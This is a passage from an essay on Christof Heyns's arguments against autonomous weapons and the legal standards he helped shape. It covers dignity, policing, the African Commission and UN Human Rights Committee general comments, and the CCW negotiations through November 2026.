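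Heyns compared autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies widely condemn laws that require a death sentence for everyone who meets certain criteria, because the legislature has decided in advance and no judge can consider the individual. In his view, the people who program or activate an autonomous weapon also decide in advance who will die, based on hypothetical cases and without facing the emergency that might justify the killing.

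The comparison is illuminating but inexact. A judge has plenty of time, and the prisoner is already in custody. Heyns acknowledged that the law of war lets commanders attack people because they belong to the enemy's forces, without showing that each one poses an immediate threat. An artillery crew firing at a distant position does not consider individuals either. Heyns allowed for this by requiring human deliberation at some point in the process leading to an attack, but not before every shot. This standard is reasonable, but it demands much less individual attention than a death sentence does.

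Other critics think dignity is the wrong concept. Dieter Birnbacher questioned the argument in the same 2016 book that included Heyns's chapter. Critics often object that it makes no difference to the dead whether a person or a computer launched the missile. Heyns replied that it makes a difference to the living, who would know that a machine might one day kill them. Sharkey (2018) accepted that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several senses, but found that other weapons do too. She advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Her point about other weapons is hard to answer, because a landmine or a bomb dropped from high altitude also gives its victims no chance to plead.

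*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* defends the argument and takes the opposite view on tactics, saying that campaigners should put dignity ahead of the danger to civilians. It reasons that engineers might one day enable machines to tell civilians from fighters, and that an argument based on their inability to do so implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians remain unharmed.

### A machine that kills fewer civilians

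Suppose an army could capture a town with soldiers and kill 100 civilians, or with fully autonomous machines and kill 60. The same number of enemy fighters would die either way. Heyns changed his answer to this kind of case. In May 2014 he told the CCW states that he could see no "quick and easy answer". Eleven months later he told them that the lives saved were "a benefit we have to do without". He reasoned that the machines would save some people by subjecting others to an undignified death, which treats those killed as a means to an end. In 2017 he added a comparison with torture, which human rights law forbids even where it might save lives.

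The comparison with torture does not quite work, because an interrogator who refuses to torture a prisoner leaves that prisoner unharmed, while an army that refuses to use the machines still kills the enemy fighters and kills 40 more civilians. Saying that the right to life is really a right to a dignified life does not help those civilians, who lose both their lives and their dignity.

Heyns had better replies. The machines would still kill 60 civilians by mistake or as collateral damage, and there might be nobody to answer for any unlawful deaths among them. He also thought a single battle was too short a period to judge by. The leaders who founded the United Nations had lived through world wars and wanted to prevent another. If machines did the killing for centuries, people might lose the incentive to prevent wars and the ability to learn from them. This worry is serious, but it is a prediction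 about consequences, so it needs the same kind of evidence as his claim about lower barriers to war.

He also doubted that the choice would always be so stark. In his favourite example, several snipers have each picked out an armed hostage-taker, and a computer fires all the rifles at the moment when every sniper has a clear shot. The computer's timing may save the hostages, but people have chosen every target. The dilemma remains only where human involvement makes the result worse, for instance because people react too slowly. Such cases may not be rare, since Heyns himself named speed as perhaps the main reason armies want autonomy.

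The idea of meaningful human control changed his recommendation. He had told the trade publication Army Technology that it was "too early to say it should be an illegal weapon". In April 2016 he called on the CCW states to ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, in both war and policing, and to allow the rest.

Much then depends on what "meaningful" means. Heyns wrote in 2017 that human control might suffice even if people only wrote the original program and kept a real power to override it. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that programmers decide on deaths in advance, so nearly all the meaningful control would have to come from the override. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) turned the main objections to autonomous weapons into tests of control. A human must be able to prevent breaches of the law, be in a position to answer for what happens, and make the decisions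 that affect people's lives. Their version is more useful to a weapon designer because it specifies what the human must do.

The debate still centres on a hypothetical machine that obeys the law. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argued against autonomous weapons even assuming they would follow the rules of war better than humans do. Like Heyns, they hold that obeying those rules is not enough.

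### Policing

Most of the debate concerned war, but Heyns thought autonomy was even harder to justify in policing. He argued this in his 2014 speech to the CCW states, which became an article in *Human Rights Quarterly* in 2016.

Human rights law limits the police far more tightly than the law of war limits soldiers. Officers may shoot to kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, normally one that will materialise within seconds. They may not kill a fleeing thief who endangers nobody, even if he will otherwise escape. They often have to judge whether someone who looks threatening intends to attack, and Heyns found it very difficult to conceive of a machine doing this reliably enough to justify deadly force.

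The stricter rules for policing also remove much of the advantage of a robot that can wait to be shot at before it fires. The law allows police to use deadly force only to protect human life. An officer under fire may therefore shoot back in self-defence, but a robot may not kill a suspect who fires at it and endangers nobody else. Supporters of police robots could count it as an advantage that a robot can hold its fire because it has no life to lose. That is a good reason to send a robot to a dangerous scene, but it does not justify letting the robot decide when to fire.

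Heyns was also concerned with force not meant to kill. Companies were already marketing machines that could spray tear gas or fire rubber bullets at crowds. One of these, the "Riobot", was intended for use during strikes at African mines. It did not use force autonomously, but he thought adding this function would be a small technical step, and he expected miners to react angrily if robots herded them "like cattle". Even force that kills nobody can violate the rights to bodily security and humane treatment. When he presented his report on policing to the General Assembly in October 2014, Common Dreams (2014) quoted him asking who is responsible "if things go wrong" once officers are less personally involved in using force.

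Heyns's article concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter from Leiden University, emphasizes that humans should continue to make decisions that involve complex and often conflicting values. In practice the two positions are close, since a decision to use force on a member of the public nearly always involves such values. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) follows Heyns in treating war and policing together, because human rights law applies in both. In *Autonomous Use of Force* (2021), a chapter published about five months after Heyns died, he and his Pretoria colleague Stuart Casey-Maslen examined whether autonomous force is compatible with the right to life.

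## From argument to legal standard: the Human Rights Committee and the years after his death

Heyns wanted his positions on machines and force included in the documents that courts, police forces and UN bodies consult to find out what the right to life requires. Governments have no duty to answer a law journal article, however persuasive it is. Between 2015 and 2020 he helped write five of these more official documents, the first of them in Africa.

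### Two texts from his years as Special Rapporteur

Nearly every African state has joined the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and the independent experts of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights monitor how they apply it. In July 2014 one of the Commission's working groups decided to write an interpretation of article 4 of the Charter, on the right to life. Heyns advised the group, and the Commission adopted the interpretation in November 2015 as *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015). The chair of the working group thanked him by name in the preface.

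The commissioners treated policing and war separately. Police officers who use advanced technology "must remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". In war, any machine autonomy in choosing human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control", a term the commissioners did not define. The stronger wording for police ("must" rather than "should") fits Heyns's view that autonomy is harder to justify in policing.

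They also wrote that the general comment creates no new standards and only explains a right that states have already accepted. This helped Heyns's cause, because if the explanation is right, governments already had the duty and need not sign anything further. But a government that objects can reply that the Commission has misread the Charter. The Commission has since quoted the sentence on meaningful human control in its own resolution on artificial intelligence and robotics.

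Heyns wrote the second text with Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, after the Human Rights Council asked in 2014 for practical recommendations on managing protests. They consulted protest organisers, human rights monitors, front-line police officers and city officials at meetings in Santiago, Pretoria, Istanbul and Geneva, and Heyns suggested a panel of nine experts to help with the drafting.

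The report they presented in March 2016 repeated the African Commission's sentence on police control almost word for word, adding "at all times". They went further in another sentence, which Stop Killer Robots quoted in *UN rapporteurs call for ban*: "Autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited." In 2013 and 2014 Heyns had asked only for a moratorium. The new sentence is two experts' advice to the Council and has no legal force, but it put a call for a ban into an official UN document a few weeks before Heyns made the same call to the CCW states.

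### The Human Rights Committee and General Comment 36

South Africa nominated Heyns for the Human Rights Committee in March 2016, and he was elected in New York on 23 June, according to the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns elected to the United Nations Human Rights Committee* (2016). He served one term, from January 2017 to December 2020. Some sources give the end date as 2021, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets the term at four years, and South Africa had nominated him for one starting in 2017. In the volume edited by Viljoen and colleagues, Aptel and her co-authors say that he decided not to stand again.

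The Committee was then writing General Comment 36, its interpretation of the right to life in article 6 of the Covenant. Nigel Rodley and Yuval Shany led the drafting. Heyns had approached them while he was Special Rapporteur about the African general comment and the revised Minnesota Protocol. After he joined the Committee, he was "heavily involved" in the paragraph on autonomous weapons, according to Aptel and her co-authors. Shany is one of those co-authors, so the account is first-hand, though it comes from a friendly colleague in a memorial book.

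The Committee adopted the general comment in October 2018. In paragraph 65 it wrote that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. It therefore concluded that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with article 6 and the rest of international law.

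Aptel and her co-authors call this a moratorium on use, which is a fair description, although the Committee did not use the word. Unlike the main recommendation in Heyns's 2013 proposal for a moratorium, the Committee's paragraph mentions development. A government might argue that the slightly ambiguous wording lets it develop a weapon as long as it does not also deploy it, but the more natural reading covers both. The paragraph is weaker on how the restriction ends, because the restriction can end without the international agreement that Heyns's moratorium required. The Committee did not say who must establish that a weapon conforms with the law, so a government could review its own weapon in private, conclude that it is lawful and go ahead.

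Paragraph 65 is also less restrictive than the position Heyns held by then. A fully autonomous machine that saved lives by targeting better than people do might satisfy it, but Heyns (2017) had rejected even such a machine. The paragraph's references to compassion and responsibility echo his arguments about mercy and accountability, but the Committee made neither dignity nor meaningful human control the test.

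The United States and Russia are both parties to the Covenant, so article 6 binds them, but the Committee's interpretation of it does not. The Committee can still use paragraph 65 to question a government about its weapons programmes when examining its periodic report, and to decide individual complaints against states that have accepted that procedure. National courts can choose whether to follow the interpretation. Governments that had told the Human Rights Council in 2013 to leave this subject to arms negotiators had the same reason to discount the Committee's interpretation. Scholars have found it more useful. Shany later examined proposals to limit military AI from the standpoint of the right to life as General Comment 36 explains it.

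### Protests and less-lethal weapons

Heyns had much more influence over General Comment 37, on the right of peaceful assembly. The Committee made him rapporteur for the comment, and he drew on the 2016 report and an interest in protest that went back to his doctorate on civil disobedience. He wrote the first draft and arranged expert workshops and a retreat for the Committee. The members finished in two years, half the time General Comment 36 had taken, and published the text in July 2020.

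Most of the document sets out general rules on peaceful assembly. The Committee held that governments may require organisers to give notice of a planned protest but may not make them ask for permission, and that the police have a duty to help an assembly take place. At Heyns's urging, it also covered online gatherings. It said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people taking part in an assembly, whether the force is lethal or less lethal.

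This rule has no exception, so showing that its machine is accurate does not exempt a police force. The Committee could more easily be strict here because human rights law already forbids nearly all use of firearms against crowds, and the rule would not deprive any army of a weapon. The rule applies only to assemblies. In a case about a machine guarding a border or a prison, a lawyer would have to rely on paragraph 65, which does have an exception.

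The fifth document covers the weapons that police use most often against crowds. Heyns had recommended in 2014 that the UN human rights office convene experts to write standards on less-lethal weapons, and he repeated the recommendation twice in 2016. He then began the work himself. From 2017 to 2019, he and the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian and human rights law, convened specialists who gradually became a drafting group. The UN human rights office adopted the project and published the result in 2020 as its guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement.

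The Omega Research Foundation, which took part in the group, credits him in *Remembering Christof Heyns* with managing the drafting. The guidance covers batons, chemical irritants, water cannon and other equipment, and identifies some weapons that police may not lawfully use. It also calls for openness about how states buy and test such weapons, proper training, and records of how often police use force and what harm results. Those records matter for tear-gas robots like those that had worried him at African mines, because non-fatal injuries may never prompt an investigation.

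The guidance has the least legal weight of the texts from 2018 to 2020. States did not negotiate it, and it is not a treaty body's interpretation of a treaty. Where it restates existing law on the use of force by police, that law already binds states. Otherwise, its effect depends on whether police forces copy it into their own rules.

Heyns died of a heart attack on 28 March 2021, aged 62, while walking in the mountains at Stellenbosch. Besides the follow-up study on the effects of UN human rights treaties, he left plans for a database that would use machine learning to keep the study up to date. He had also been leading discussions at the African Commission on how to curb excessive force by the police, according to Bradlow and Viljoen.

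### The draft that governments negotiated

The CCW talks in Geneva continued after his death. In 2023 the member states told their Group of Governmental Experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a single draft from session to session. The December 2025 version, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how far the talks had taken up Heyns's concerns.

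On accountability, the experts provisionally agreed that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They wanted states to hold individuals accountable for using these weapons, through a responsible human chain of command, and to investigate possible violations of the law of war. After his experience with Sri Lanka, Heyns would probably have found the provision on investigations too weak, because it covers only "internal mechanisms".

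The draft also includes human control, which it calls "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The experts described this in more practical terms than the African Commission or Heyns had used for meaningful human control. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a machine may make by itself, and should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission. They should also make sure that people can switch the weapon off "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall could meet this condition if it had a self-destruct timer, whereas in 2017 Heyns relied heavily on a person's real power to override the machine.

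The experts mentioned neither human dignity nor human rights law. They came closest when they required human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), and referred to "due regard for ethical considerations". Lawyers could at least argue that "international law" included human rights.

In 2026 states removed even these openings for human rights law. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the group's final session on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty welcomed the words "in particular IHL" because they implied that other law also applied. She asked negotiators to add explicit references to human rights law later. The states adopted their report four days afterwards. By then they had narrowed the text from international law in general to humanitarian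 law alone and cut the reference to ethics, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). They had also removed the design and development of weapons, which the Human Rights Committee had included in 2018, and the requirements that a weapon be predictable and its decisions explainable. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but still thinks it is a sufficient basis for a treaty.

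The report defines the weapons, which states had failed to do for more than a decade. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main purpose. A weapon counts if its operators choose a category of targets and the machine picks targets within it, but it seems not to count if the people planning the attack have chosen a particular enemy formation. Heyns had made much the same distinction in 2017 with his example of a weapon that looks for one face.

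At the same session, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the references to human judgement and control create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. On this reading, states have no duty to ensure meaningful human control unless humanitarian law imposes one. The African Commission had also denied that it was creating new standards, but because it held that the right to life already requires such control.

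### Weapons that target people

The report's biggest gap is that it does not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, pressed for such a ban in August 2026. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed outlawing any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC argued that such weapons would endanger civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warned that weapons built for war might pass to the police, whose use of them would probably be incompatible with human rights law.

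The ICRC's proposal is stricter than Heyns's. He would have allowed a machine to fire at people if humans kept meaningful control, as in his sniper example. The ICRC's rule is easier to apply, because an inspector can check whether a weapon's sensors are meant to detect people more easily than whether an officer's control was meaningful. It would also achieve most of what Heyns wanted without requiring states to agree about dignity.

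Dignity has remained part of the public campaign. *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (JURIST, 2026) reports an ICRC expert's statement that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", which is close to what Heyns called death by algorithm. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN disarmament office told reporters that the decision to take a life must always remain with a human being (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, The Irish Times, 2026).

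Sources disagree about how widely armies already use autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called them "already a reality". An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), also said that countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. But ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), published in the same month as the ICRC's paper, noted that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed their use on the battlefield.

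Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Nobody doubts that armies use missile defences that can fire by themselves, but it is much harder to establish whether a machine has chosen a human being and killed him without anyone's approval. A drone strike looks the same from the ground whether a pilot or a program picked the target, and the army that launched it holds the software and the records. Heyns had faced the same problem with ordinary shootings. The evidence shows that the technology is in service, but not how many people it has killed without a human decision.

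### The 2026 votes and the review conference

Most governments now say they want rules. In the UN General Assembly, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, though Stop Killer Robots (2025) called it modest because it did not launch treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots reported that the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted another on 29 October 2026, with 163 states in favour. The Assembly decides by majority, so the large military powers cannot block a resolution there, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding.

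Support had also grown in the CCW, which works by consensus. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Seven governments led the push for a binding protocol, including Brazil and Austria, which had both spoken in the 2013 debate on Heyns's report.

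Instead of granting a negotiating mandate, the conference on 21 November gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument. It postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia alone, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that both countries resisted. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

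The new mandate improves on the old one because the group will now draft an instrument rather than only its elements. But even a binding protocol would leave out much of what Heyns cared about. The CCW applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Human Rights Watch says humanitarian law has dominated the debate because of the choice of this forum. Unless states also negotiate elsewhere, a person facing an autonomous weapon used by police will have to rely on general human rights law and on the paragraphs Heyns helped write in Banjul and Geneva.
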